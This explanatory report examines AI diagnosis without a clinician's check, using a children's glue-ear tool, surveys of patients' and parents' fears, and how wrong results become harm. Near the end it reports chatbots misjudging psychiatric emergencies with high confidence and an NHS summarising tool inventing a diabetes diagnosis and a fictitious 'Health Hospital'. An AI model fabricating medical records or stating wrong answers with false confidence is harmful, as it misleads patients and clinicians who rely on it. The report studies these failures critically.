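# AI diagnosis without a clinician's check: what patients and parents fear, and the safeguards meant to protect them

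## What automated diagnosis is, and how a result goes unchecked

Automated diagnosis is the use of software to suggest or issue a diagnosis from an image, a test result, a medical record or a patient's own answers. Most such software now relies on machine learning. Developers give a program many past cases that clinicians have already diagnosed, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match theirs as closely as possible. Any such software is a diagnostic tool, whether it offers a suggestion to a doctor or sends a result straight to a patient. An unchecked result, which may well be correct, is one that somebody acts on before any clinician has judged whether it is right.

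This report's running example is a tool for diagnosing glue ear in children, which researchers at Cardiff Metropolitan University are developing with hospitals in China. Glue ear (otitis media with effusion) is fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. It affects roughly 50 to 90% of children under five, according to the review *Wideband Tympanometry Findings in Otitis Media with Effusion*, and often causes no obvious symptoms. The Health Research Authority's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Diagnose 'Glue Ear' in Children* puts the number of children seen with it in NHS primary care at about 200,000 a year. *Exploring Parental Experiences of Childhood Ear Health Clinics* (Stephens, Northcott and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which general practitioners diagnosed middle-ear disease correctly about half the time, compared with around 74% for ear, nose and throat specialists.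 A quick, objective test that a nurse or family doctor could use is therefore appealing.

The test uses a small probe in the ear canal, which plays quiet clicks while the air pressure in the canal changes and records how much of the sound energy the middle ear absorbs. A healthy middle ear absorbs much of the sound and passes it on, but fluid behind the eardrum makes it absorb less. Grais, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing wideband absorbance immittance in normal and ears with otitis media*, laid out each measurement as a grid of 107 sound frequencies by 51 pressures, which gives 5,457 absorbance values between zero and one. Average absorbance peaked at 0.76 in normal ears and about 0.5 in ears with glue ear. Few clinicians can read such a grid by eye. The model treats it as an image and classifies it as normal or glue ear.

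In *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and 'Glue Ear' Diagnosis*, Bennett, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented the tool to clinicians, patients and parents in a short scenario. A community paediatrician sees a five-year-old with frequent ear problems and hearing difficulties, asks about symptoms and medical history, and arranges the test. The software then suggests an "85% likelihood" of glue ear. That figure applies to one child, whereas the tool's accuracy is how often it is right across many ears. The 85% means what a parent would naturally take it to mean only if about 85 of every 100 children given that figure turn out to have glue ear, and researchers have to test this separately.

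### How accurate the glue-ear tool is

The 2021 study used 672 measurements from five hospitals in Beijing, Guangzhou and Xuzhou, 249 from ears with glue ear and 423 from normal ears. Grais and colleagues split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82% across model types. Convolutional neural networks, a design common in image recognition, were the most accurate.

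An accuracy of 82% counts two kinds of error together. The tool can miss the disease in a patient who has it (a false negative) or report it in a patient who doesn't (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly clears. One of the two best models had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%, so it missed about 31 of every 100 people with the disease and wrongly flagged about 10 of every 100 people without it.

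| | Tool reports glue ear | Tool reports normal |
|---|---|---|
| 249 ears with glue ear | 172 (correct) | 77 (missed cases) |
| 423 normal ears | 42 (false alarms) | 381 (correct) |

So the model missed about three in ten of the ears it was built to detect. Its overall accuracy looks better because most of the ears in the data were normal; a program that called every ear normal would have scored 63%. Developers can train a model to miss fewer cases. When Grais and colleagues penalized the model more heavily for each missed case during training, its sensitivity rose by 5%. Such a change usually produces more false alarms, so somebody has to make the only partly technical decision about which error matters more.

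How likely a result is to be right also depends on who takes the test. In the 2021 data, more than a third of the ears had glue ear, and about 80% of the model's positive results were right. Suppose instead that a practice tests 1,000 ears and 200 of them have glue ear. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would find 138 of the 200, miss 62, and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 normal ears. Only 63% of its positive results would be right.

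Later papers report higher accuracy. Grais, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *An advanced machine learning approach for high accuracy automated diagnosis*, collected 1,177 sets of measurements and used two networks, one for the whole grid and another for the small regions where normal and affected ears differ most. Accuracy was 96.6%, 94.1% and 90.7% in their three age groups. A conference paper, *A multimodal machine learning framework* (2025), reports 98.27% for another design. These are large improvements on 82%, but accuracy alone doesn't show how the remaining errors divide between missed cases and false alarms.

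Accuracy would probably be lower in an ordinary doctor's surgery. The 2021 study labelled ears using otoscopy (looking at the eardrum) and conventional tympanometry (an older pressure test), so its accuracy figure measures agreement with those tests, which are sometimes wrong. People in its normal group had no history of middle-ear disease. A child who is getting over an ear infection, and whose eardrum still looks a little odd, doesn't fit clearly into either group, and doctors see many such children. Chung, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, warn that a model may do well on selected cases but help less with the uncertain ones its developers left out. They also cite a model, based on the same kind of sound measurement, that detected middle-ear disease with 92.6% accuracy but could not reliably tell glue ear from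 acute infection.

The figures of 74 to 82% for the first models and over 90% for the later one come from past hospital data. Bennett and colleagues state that nobody has yet established the tool's accuracy in unselected children in primary care, where its makers want it to work. It still needs a prospective study, which would recruit children first and then compare the tool's answers with a trusted diagnosis. The Cardiff group planned one. ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose 'glue ear' in children* (2021), an entry in a public trial registry, describes a plan to recruit 125 children under 12 and randomly assign them to clinicians who would or would not see the tool's output. The Health Research Authority records that a research ethics committee gave the application an unfavourable opinion in December 2021. It is unclear whether a later application succeeded. The registry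 entry is marked "completed", but it was last edited before enrolment was due to begin and contains no results.

### Degrees of automation

The same software can have a little or a lot of power over what happens to a patient. At the lowest level of automation, the software provides advice and a clinician decides. The doctor looks in the child's ear, hears from the parent about the television volume, and weighs the 85% with everything else. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a current tool of this type, a stethoscope tested in NHS general practice that helps doctors spot early signs of heart disease.

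At the middle degree of automation, the tool produces a diagnosis and a clinician confirms it. The software might enter "glue ear" in the record and draft the referral letter, which a clinician then approves or rejects. This differs from advice because the clinician starts from a finished answer and needs a reason to change it.

At the highest degree of automation, the parent receives the tool's result, and the child goes onto a waiting list or goes home, without a clinician considering that particular result. A tool is autonomous if its makers have designed it, and a regulator or health service has authorised it, to issue some or all of its results this way. For example, a tool may clear patients who look healthy without a clinician's involvement and pass everyone else to a clinician.

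In clinician review, a qualified person judges a tool's result before it takes effect and can change it. Human oversight is broader and includes audit, monitoring and the power to switch a tool off. An autonomous tool can therefore be under human oversight even if no clinician reviews its individual results, so a parent can't tell from a promise of "human oversight" whether anyone will look at their child's result.

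Product descriptions are a poor guide to how automated a tool is. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use AI in health care. The interviews were about "agentic" systems, which companies promote as able to plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The researchers found no shared definition of "agentic" and concluded that the systems work under near-total human oversight in practice. They also describe the line between assistive and autonomous tools as contested.

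The glue-ear tool's developers intend it to support a clinician, who remains responsible for the diagnosis and any referral. However, the survey scenario did not specify who would make the final decision, and one question asked how far people would trust "a diagnosis provided by the AI-application", so a respondent could reasonably have pictured any of the three arrangements. Which one applies depends on the clinic's procedure, meaning who sees the output, when they see it, and whether anything happens before they do.

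### By design, by habit and by absence

A result can escape a clinician's judgement in three ways, and only one of them requires an autonomous tool.

Some results go unchecked by design, because someone has decided in advance that the tool's result should stand without review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Tools like this usually answer one narrow question, which is partly why they can exist alongside the heavily supervised systems that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues heard about.

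A result can go unchecked **by habit**, when a clinician who is supposed to review it accepts it without really looking. Under the procedure this counts as a check, and it is probably recorded as one. In a Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 eardrum images to 259 primary-care doctors and medical students, then showed them again with diagnoses that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the diagnoses, 18 of them right and three wrong. On the three images with a wrong suggestion, the participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Overall it rose from 64% to 75%, since most of the suggestions were correct. The participants had 30 seconds to look at each image on a screen, so the experiment cannot show how often busy clinicians in a real surgery accept a result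 without looking. It does show that people can look and still accept a machine's wrong answer, a tendency known as automation bias.

A result can go unchecked because no clinician is involved at any point. For example, a parent might describe a child's earache to a general-purpose chatbot and cancel the next day's appointment because the answer sounded reassuring. Nobody in the health service would know that this had happened, and the company behind the chatbot may never have offered it as a diagnostic tool.

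These three routes need different remedies. A regulator can demand evidence before it authorises an autonomous tool, but that does little about a tired clinician who approves everything. Neither regulating clinics nor improving habits inside them will protect a parent who uses a tool at home on a phone. The glue-ear tool could go unchecked by any of these routes. A health service could let it issue results alone, a nurse could come to rely on it, or families could get a version directly.

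### Who has a stake, and why a parent's position differs

Patients bear the consequences of a wrong result. Clinicians have to work with the tool and may have to answer for the outcome. Makers choose the data and set the balance between missed cases and false alarms, while health services decide where to use the tool in the clinic and how much it may do alone. Surveys often group parents and other carers with patients. Bennett and colleagues, for example, combined 15 carers and 10 patients into one group of "service users" because the numbers were small, but they acknowledge that the two may differ in how they see risk and in their role in decisions.

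An adult who is wrongly given the all-clear for a hearing problem can notice that conversations are still hard to follow and go back, but a child of two or three may not know that anything is wrong. *Comparative evaluation of machine learning models for enhancing diagnostic accuracy*, a study of glue ear in children with enlarged adenoids, notes that young children have limited ability to recognise and describe subtle changes in their hearing, which makes it harder for carers to catch the problem early. Chung and colleagues caution that young children may not report symptoms reliably, and that a child may have a symptom even if it is missing from the record.

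The parent therefore notices the signs, supplies most of the history and decides whether to accept the result for a child who cannot weigh it. The parent may also have to get the child through the test. Stephens and colleagues interviewed ten parents of children with middle-ear disease in Adelaide, and three described their children's reluctance to have their ears examined and the need to hold them down. One recalled a son who disliked the headphones for a hearing test at two but cooperated at four. A probe that takes under a minute per ear and needs no answers from the child would spare families some of this. But it also removes one occasion when a clinician watches the child respond to sound. If the software then reports a normal ear, the parent may be the only person able to question the result.

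## What patients and parents fear, and the reasons they give

Very few people want software to diagnose them without a human checking the result, but about half would accept its help with that check. The clearest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a report on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Pew listed eight tasks and asked whether people were open to AI doing each one on its own, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it at all. Six of the tasks appear below.

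| Task | AI on its own | AI with a human's final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Analyzing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |

Half of the respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis in some form, but only 3% were if no human reviewed it. Without human review, support also drops from 66% to 6% for scans, but less sharply for scheduling, from 73% to 29%. People insist on human review most where a mistake could harm their health or lose them their insurance cover.

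Although 41% rejected AI in diagnosis altogether, only 26% rejected it for scans. This gap is harder to explain, because doctors often reach a diagnosis by reading a scan. Perhaps people take "analyzing" to mean that someone else makes the decision. The glue-ear tool both reads a test and names a disease, so parents might react differently depending on which description they hear.

Pew did not specify who would do the human review or how thorough it would be. It could mean a doctor examining the child again or clicking "approve" between appointments.

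Many people are uneasy about AI even when a doctor is involved. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, twice the share who said they would be comfortable. Pew's breakdown, *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable*, puts discomfort at 65% among women and 54% among men, and at 65% among people on lower incomes and 49% among those on upper incomes. Adults under 30 were the most uncomfortable age group, at 68%. The figure for women matters in children's medicine because women usually made up most of the parents researchers met in clinics.

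Doubts about accuracy can't fully explain this. In the same survey, 24% expected AI to make diagnoses less accurate, 29% expected it to make them more accurate, and nearly a third were unsure. But 47% expected it to damage the relationship between patients and doctors.

In a British survey, *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, Agarwal, Salami and colleagues (2025) put 33 questions to 146 adults between June 2022 and May 2023, mostly about software that reads children's X-rays. Of these adults, 64% expected the software to be more accurate than doctors or nurses at finding problems on bone X-rays, but 66% said they would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check even if the software was better. At least 44 of the 146 held both views, so greater accuracy alone wouldn't remove their wish for a check. The share who wanted a check rose to 79% for scans that look for cancer.

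Only 58 of the 146 described themselves as parents. The others were grandparents, aunts, uncles, carers or people who work with children. More than a third had a postgraduate degree, and the researchers advertised partly through a charity for people with brittle bones, so the percentages are a poor guide to British parents in general. The combination of views is still useful because it shows that a person can believe the machine is accurate and refuse to let it work alone.

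### What worries people most

The survey closest to the running example is by Bennett, Zhao and colleagues, who used the glue-ear scenario. It ran online from June to October 2024 and had 95 participants, including 46 clinicians, mostly audiologists, and 25 patients or carers with experience of glue ear. Participants chose as many items as they liked from a list of possible concerns about using AI to diagnose the condition.

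| Concern about AI in glue-ear diagnosis | Patients and carers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | 65% | 58% |
| The basis of the tool's decisions | 62% | 53% |
| Errors | 50% | 62% |
| Loss of human connection | 46% | 56% |
| Dependence on AI | 42% | 33% |
| Regulation | 38% | 42% |
| Clinicians' skills | 35% | 44% |
| Inaccurate predictions | 27% | 53% |
| Not flexible enough for every patient | 23% | 51% |
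| Confidentiality | 15% | 22% |

The percentages for patients and carers are based on 26 answers, so each person accounts for almost four percentage points. Only one more person chose responsibility than chose the basis of decisions, and the top three concerns are better treated as a group than as a ranking. Thirteen patients and carers chose "errors" and only seven chose "inaccurate predictions", although the two overlap in meaning. People may have understood "errors" as mistakes that reach the patient and "inaccuracy" as a technical property of the software.

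In two surveys of children's families at hospitals and clinics, error was the most common fear. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Parents’ understanding and attitudes toward the application of AI in pediatric healthcare*, surveyed 185 family members of children at a county hospital in Fuzhou, China. The 146 who already knew that AI had uses in children's health care answered questions about its drawbacks. Of these, 52% chose inaccuracy and the risk of misdiagnosis, 44.5% chose unclear responsibility for a misdiagnosis, and about 25% chose the lack of human touch. Most had chatbots such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek in mind, which a parent can use at home with no clinician involved. Berghea, Ionescu and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Healthcare*, surveyed parents and grandparents at specialist children's clinics and found that 70.1% feared errors.

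Privacy is the one concern whose apparent importance changes greatly with how a survey asks about it. When people picked their worries from a list, only 15% of patients and carers in the Cardiff survey chose confidentiality, and 17% of the Chinese parents chose data privacy and security. But 55% of Agarwal and colleagues' respondents agreed that their child's data might fall into the wrong hands, and 51% of Pew's respondents expected AI to make health information less secure, when researchers asked them directly. People readily agree with a worry that is suggested to them, even if they wouldn't have picked it themselves, so any single percentage about AI and health should be read with the question format in mind.

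Interviews explain the reasons behind these choices better than tick-box surveys do. Stephens and colleagues interviewed nine mothers and one father of children with ear disease at an Adelaide hospital in 2022 and 2023, for about 19 minutes each. None had heard of AI in ear diagnosis before. *Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026) draws on longer interviews with 20 parents of chronically ill children in rural Iran and 15 health workers who serve such families. The children had conditions such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy, so their parents made medical judgements every day, often hours from a specialist.

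### An error that nobody notices

In interviews, people link their fear of errors to who would catch them. Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, interviewed nine heart patients, 16 clinicians and five software developers, all with some connection to software that reads stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart under strain). The patients raised over-reliance much more often than the clinicians or developers did. One patient thought staff could easily start assuming the machine was correct, and that the challenge would be to "always, always keep that open mind".

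Respondents to the Cardiff survey described two versions of this failure in their written comments. One was unsure "whether a clinician will have any oversight", and another expected that "doctors will be nervous about overriding AI decision". A health service can fix the first problem by requiring clinician review, but not the second, because a clinician who reviews the AI's result may still defer to it. Measuring how often clinicians defer takes experiments rather than patients' impressions, but the Swedish eardrum study has already shown that it happens.

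One parent in Adelaide had a similar experience that didn't involve AI. A hearing test in the city had pointed to a problem, but a repeat test in the family's country town was normal. They still went ahead with surgery to insert grommets, the small tubes that let air into the middle ear, and the surgeon found a build-up of glue-like fluid. The parent said they wouldn't have had the operation if they had relied on the second test. Stephens and colleagues point out that fluid comes and goes, so the second test may have been accurate when it was done. The parent still saw it as a near miss, and the family travelled to city specialists for health care as a result.

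The family had reason to doubt the reassuring result because a second result disagreed with it, but a parent who receives a single all-clear from an autonomous tool has no such reason. A mistaken all-clear for glue ear is also harder to notice because the condition often comes without the pain or fever of an acute infection, so the child may have no symptoms strong enough to make the parent question the result.

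Another of the Adelaide parents couldn't imagine taking a child's problem to a machine and said there still had to be "some sort of gatekeeper". This parent wanted a person to hear the complaint first and decide what to test for. Clinician review usually comes at the end, so a tool could have every result reviewed and still disappoint this parent if the reviewer was a remote specialist who had never met the child.

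### A child who is not typical

Parents also doubt that software can account for what is different about their own child. A mother in Shamsi and colleagues' study would let AI remind her about medicines or warn her about symptoms, but for serious decisions that could affect her child's life, she wanted a doctor who could "see and understand my child's unique needs". Many of the other parents set a similar limit.

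In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) tested whether a belief of this kind makes people resist medical AI. They offered students a free stress assessment, telling some that a doctor would carry it out and others that a computer would. They gave both groups the same figure for past accuracy. About 40% signed up for the doctor, but only about a quarter for the computer, so something other than the stated accuracy must have put people off.

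In further experiments, the three researchers traced the reluctance to what they called uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will treat a person as an average case and overlook what sets them apart. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more strongly. The resistance went away when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it, and when participants judged care for someone else.

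That last result makes the theory hard to apply to parents, who are also choosing for someone else. But choosing for an anonymous person in an experiment is very different from choosing for one's own child. A parent who knows that her son panics at headphones, or has had six infections since the spring, probably doesn't see him as average. It would take an experiment with parents to find out whether the theory applies to them.

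A later experiment suggests that a doctor's involvement may not be enough to reassure people. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, varying only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that AI had produced it, either alone or with a doctor. This fits Pew's finding that most Americans would feel uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI. It fits less well with the surveys in which people accept AI as long as a human checks it, though people may accept such an arrangement and still think less of the advice.

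The Cardiff survey is also evidence against uniqueness as the main explanation. The item closest to this worry was that AI "is not flexible enough to be applied to every patient". Six of the 26 patients and carers chose it, compared with 23 of 45 clinicians. When Bennett and colleagues asked about health care in general, only three of 25 patients and carers chose it. Perhaps people feel this worry but don't recognise it in such abstract wording, or perhaps a test for fluid in the ear seems to need less tailoring than the treatment of a child with epilepsy.

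The worry has a factual basis for glue ear, because the first models were trained on few children who fall between clearly healthy and clearly affected. One Adelaide mother raised a similar concern when she asked how clear a picture anyone could get of an ear with so much fluid in it. Stephens and colleagues attribute her question partly to a gap in her knowledge of ear disease, but poor or unusual input is a real problem for any diagnostic tool.

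A parent may also want the tool because their child is unusual. Another Adelaide parent had a son with developmental delays who couldn't show the audiologist what he was hearing, as the standard test required. This parent hoped a machine might pick up some response that didn't depend on his cooperation. The glue-ear tool would partly meet this hope, but it doesn't measure hearing, and somebody still has to get the probe into the child's ear. A respondent to the Cardiff survey who had two children with glue ear stressed how much it helped when the clinician kept them involved, "especially for children with additional needs".

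### Nobody to answer for the mistake

Responsibility was the top concern for patients and carers in Cardiff and the second for parents in Fuzhou. Bennett and colleagues note that it was not prominent in earlier studies, and suggest that people now think more about the consequences of using AI. Their own scenario left open who would make the final decision, and naming the paediatrician might have produced a lower figure. This explanation fits the Fuzhou result less well, because the parents there were thinking of chatbots they had heard of or used.

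Whom people hold responsible for a mistake depends on whether they expect a clinician to be involved. In a survey by Agarwal and colleagues, 75% said that the hospital should be responsible if AI working without a doctor or nurse makes a mistake. In an earlier version of the survey for children and young people, 66% said the same. The parents in Adelaide, who assumed that a professional would be using the tool, held that person responsible, and one said of the practitioner making the diagnosis, "that would be on them".

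Both answers are reasonable. When a clinician reviews a result, a parent can name the person who accepted it and go back to them. Without that review, the parent has to pursue an institution, or a company that the family has never dealt with. If the parent used a chatbot at home, there may be no hospital to hold responsible. Legal responsibility may differ from what parents expect.

Shamsi and colleagues report that a nurse in Iran worried that, without training and firm privacy rules, staff would have to monitor the tools and "explain every AI decision to worried families", which she called a huge burden. Making clinicians responsible for everything might reassure parents, but it would add to that burden, and clinicians may have little control over the tool.

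### No explanation to question

Sixteen of the 26 patients and carers in Cardiff worried about what the tool's decisions were based on. In the interviews, this worry seems to be about being able to argue with a decision. A mother in Adelaide waited more than an hour with her son before the doctor looked at him briefly and advised waiting a few months. She had seen him in pain several times and couldn't understand the advice, because nobody had told her the reason for it. Another parent contrasted ear disease with an X-ray, where a doctor can point to the problem, and described "relying on the doctor's word rather than what I can see for myself".

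These complaints are about doctors, and both parents thought technology might help. If the image of the eardrum appeared on a screen, they could look at it with the clinician and ask about it. But the examples the researchers gave them involved photographs, whereas the Cardiff tool uses a grid of sound measurements that would mean nothing to most parents and many doctors. Bennett and colleagues suggest that specialists might benefit from seeing which parts of the grid influenced the result, while families would benefit more from a plain account of what the result means, how far to trust it and what happens next.

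Parents seem to want to know how accurate an AI tool is. In the Cardiff survey, 84% of patients and carers said knowing the tool's accuracy would help them accept it, while 64% wanted to know how it works. Agarwal and colleagues found that 72% wanted to know how accurate the AI was when they received a child's results, and 71% wanted to be asked for permission before it was used. But an accuracy figure alone can mislead, because it doesn't show how many affected ears the tool misses.

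People want more than information from an explanation. One of the Iranian mothers worried that doctors who leaned on AI would lose their personal connection with families, and said that trust was also "about feeling heard". A father there said that no machine could replace the comfort of a doctor who understood his fears as well as the symptoms. A printout can give reasons for a result, but if a parent disagrees, a doctor can listen to the objection, reconsider, and perhaps order another test.

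### Lost skills and no fallback

Some patients fear that clinicians will eventually have used AI tools for so long that they can't manage without them. In *AI in Neurological Health Care*, Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett (2026) held two online focus groups in Ireland with 15 people who had a neurological condition or a relative with one. Loss of skill through over-reliance was one of the three main concerns, along with harm from the technology and the poor state of the country's health data. In the Cardiff survey, 11 of the 26 patients and carers chose dependence on AI as a concern, and nine chose clinicians' skills.

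The English heart patients linked doctors' loss of skill to the risk of the machine failing. They mentioned cyber-attacks and asked what the contingency plans were. One asked, "If it crashes, what happens then in the hospital world?" Another wanted doctors and software to work side by side, so that if something happened a doctor could "still fall back on their skills" and make the diagnosis on paper. This backup works only if clinicians keep practising the task the machine has taken over, which reduces the time the machine saves.

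The fear that clinicians will lose their skills applies less to glue ear in primary care, because general practitioners diagnose middle-ear disease correctly only about half the time. If the tool failed in a local surgery, the family would be roughly where they are now, waiting for a specialist. The larger risk is that a health service that buys the tool will train fewer people to use a tympanometer or examine an eardrum properly, or will let its specialist clinics shrink. A failure would then leave families worse off than before the tool arrived. None of the interviewees described the risk in these terms, but it follows from their questions about contingency.

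### Why some people trust the tool more than the staff

Many of the same people have high hopes for these tools, often because clinicians have already failed them. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey, 82 of the 146 respondents said a child in their care had broken a bone, and 65 of those said staff had missed the break on the first X-ray. Of these 65, 86% expected AI to be more accurate than doctors or nurses, compared with 44% of people with no such fracture history. The reported rate of missed breaks, 79%, is far above the 5 to 19% that the researchers give for emergency clinicians. They suspect that recruiting through the brittle-bone charity partly explains the gap. The survey therefore over-represents families with a grievance and may overstate how much the wider public expects of AI.

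In interviews, one Irish participant said their family had spent ten years getting a diagnosis for a son. Another, who had seen several specialists for separate symptoms, thought software might have recognized them as a single syndrome. An Adelaide parent who worked with data guessed that a surgeon would be right 80% of the time and a well-trained machine 90%. The heart patients pointed out that computers don't get tired or distracted. In rural Iran, where a worsening cough could mean a day's travel and borrowed money, a mother called a chatbot that could guide her through a breathing crisis "a lifeline", though she wanted its guidance only until she reached the clinic.

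Parents weigh the tool against the care they can actually get. A family with a good specialist nearby has little to gain from an unchecked result, but one that would otherwise wait months, or go without, may reasonably accept more risk. Most of the surveys leave this comparison out, because they ask whether people would prefer a human check without saying how much longer it would take. In the survey that came closest, by Agarwal and colleagues, 58% agreed that they didn't mind whether AI or a member of staff looked at the scan, as long as the result came quickly, but 79% agreed that they didn't mind how long it took or whether AI did it, as long as the result was accurate. The answers weren't entirely consistent, since at least 35 people who said they didn't mind who read the scan also wanted a doctor or nurse to check it.

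In the Cardiff survey on AI diagnosis of glue ear, clinicians were more likely than patients and carers to worry about inaccurate predictions (53% vs 27%) and flexibility (51% vs 23%). Both differences were statistically significant. Of the patients and carers, 44% said they would trust the tool's diagnosis quite a lot or a great deal, compared with 26% of clinicians, but the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

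Clinicians may worry more because they know how varied real ears are and how poor a measurement can be when a child won't keep still. If so, patients' relative calm is a reason to protect them more, since the people most exposed to an error are the least likely to expect it. Another possible explanation is that clinicians have a professional interest in finding fault with a tool that does part of their job. The English heart study gives some support to the first explanation. Clinicians there who had used the software judged their own diagnoses to be better and overruled it when the two disagreed, but they were judging their own performance. In Cardiff, 38% of patients and carers were not at all familiar with AI in health care, compared with 21% of clinicians, so some of the patients' and carers' trust may reflect how little they had heard about it.

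In other surveys, however, people who had more education or knew more about AI viewed it more favourably. Berghea and colleagues found that 22% of caregivers with postgraduate degrees were averse to AI involvement, compared with 55% of those who had finished only high school. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey, 79% of people who rated their knowledge of AI as above average expected it to do better than the staff, compared with 48% of the rest. Online surveys about AI tend to attract educated and interested people. Bennett and colleagues, who recruited through professional networks and social media, warn that this probably made their results more favourable. If so, parents in general are warier than these studies suggest, and those whom researchers hear from least may object most strongly.

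It is also unclear whether people want the human check permanently or only for now. The Irish focus groups wanted clinicians to review scans read by AI until somebody had assured the technology's quality, a condition that a good enough tool could one day meet. Agarwal and colleagues' respondents wanted a check "even if" the AI was better, so no improvement in accuracy would remove that demand. A health service that plans to withdraw clinician review once a tool is proven would probably satisfy the focus groups but not Agarwal and colleagues' respondents.

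Almost all of these opinions concern tools that the respondents had never used. The main exception is the parents in Fuzhou, where 108 of the 146 who knew about AI in children's health care had already used it for that purpose. Of the 146, 74% chose convenience as an advantage, but only 22% considered the information very accurate, and 71% considered it partly accurate. At least 38 of them had used AI even though they named misdiagnosis as one of its main drawbacks. A parent's fear of a wrong answer is therefore a weak guide to whether that parent will use AI when a child is ill.

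## How a wrong or missing result turns into harm

A wrong result harms a child only when a parent or clinician acts on it, or does nothing because of it. Several things have to go wrong between the result and the harm, and at most of those points somebody could still notice the error.

### From the test to the result

Errors often start with a poor measurement or image. The probe in the glue-ear test has to seal the ear canal, and a child who wriggles or cries can break the seal. Song, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Technology for Diagnosing Middle Ear Diseases* that earwax and infants' narrow ear canals also make it harder for a doctor to see the eardrum. Software trained only on the categories "normal" and "glue ear" will usually assign even a bad measurement to one of them.

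A chatbot's input is whatever the user types or uploads, and a parent may leave out a symptom without knowing that it matters. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The service judged urgency correctly 78% of the time with the extra findings but 55% of the time without them, and few parents have blood tests to hand when a child falls ill in the evening.

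The order of the information can matter too. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a woman in China who uploaded photographs of an injury taken on different days. The AI mistook the later stage of healing for a worsening wound, and changed its answer when she corrected the order.

The model can also fail on a good input if the patient differs from those in its training data, such as a child recovering from an ear infection. Song and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of software that classifies middle-ear images and found accuracies from 48.7% to 99.16%. The studies used different images and different lists of diseases, so a clinic can't assume that one study's accuracy will hold for its own patients.

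The output may then give no hint that anything is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to judge the urgency of psychiatric cases and rate their own confidence. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high. The chatbots underrated an emergency 23 times, each time with high confidence, so a user couldn't have spotted the dangerous answers by looking for signs of doubt.

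Sometimes no result arrives because the software rejects a measurement or crashes, or because a letter goes to an old address. A family that expects to hear only if something is wrong will probably take silence as good news. A chatbot can leave a similar gap by discussing the symptoms at length without stating how soon to see a doctor. Rejecting a poor measurement is safer than guessing, but only if somebody then sees the child.

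### Errors that enter the record

Doubts about a result tend to disappear once it is in a medical record. An "85% likelihood" of glue ear may become "glue ear" in a referral letter, and the next clinician may not know that the diagnosis came from software.

Software errors led to inappropriate treatment long before the current generation of AI. For decades, hospital machines that record the heart's electrical activity have printed a suggested reading on the trace. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, rechecked the traces of 1,085 patients in whom the software had reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The software had been wrong about 382 of them. Doctors corrected most of these errors but left 92 patients with the wrong reading, and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including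 drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. The researchers worked from the traces and medical records, so the errors and the treatment are well established. Patients given drugs to prevent clots by mistake risk serious bleeding from treatment for a disease they don't have.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in London in 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him. An entry marked as generated by "Annie AI", a tool that summarises incoming documents for GP practices, stated that he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and listed medicines and doses. The entry appeared around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but it didn't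 mention tonsillitis. It also gave the address of a fictitious "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

Nolan saw the records, and Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, accepted that the practice had saved a false entry. Nolan presumes that the entry caused the screening invitation, but this is less certain. Accounts of why the entry was saved also differ, though both could be right. Noble called it a one-off human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted the mistakes but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips were "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health, the company behind the tool, didn't respond to Nolan's questions.

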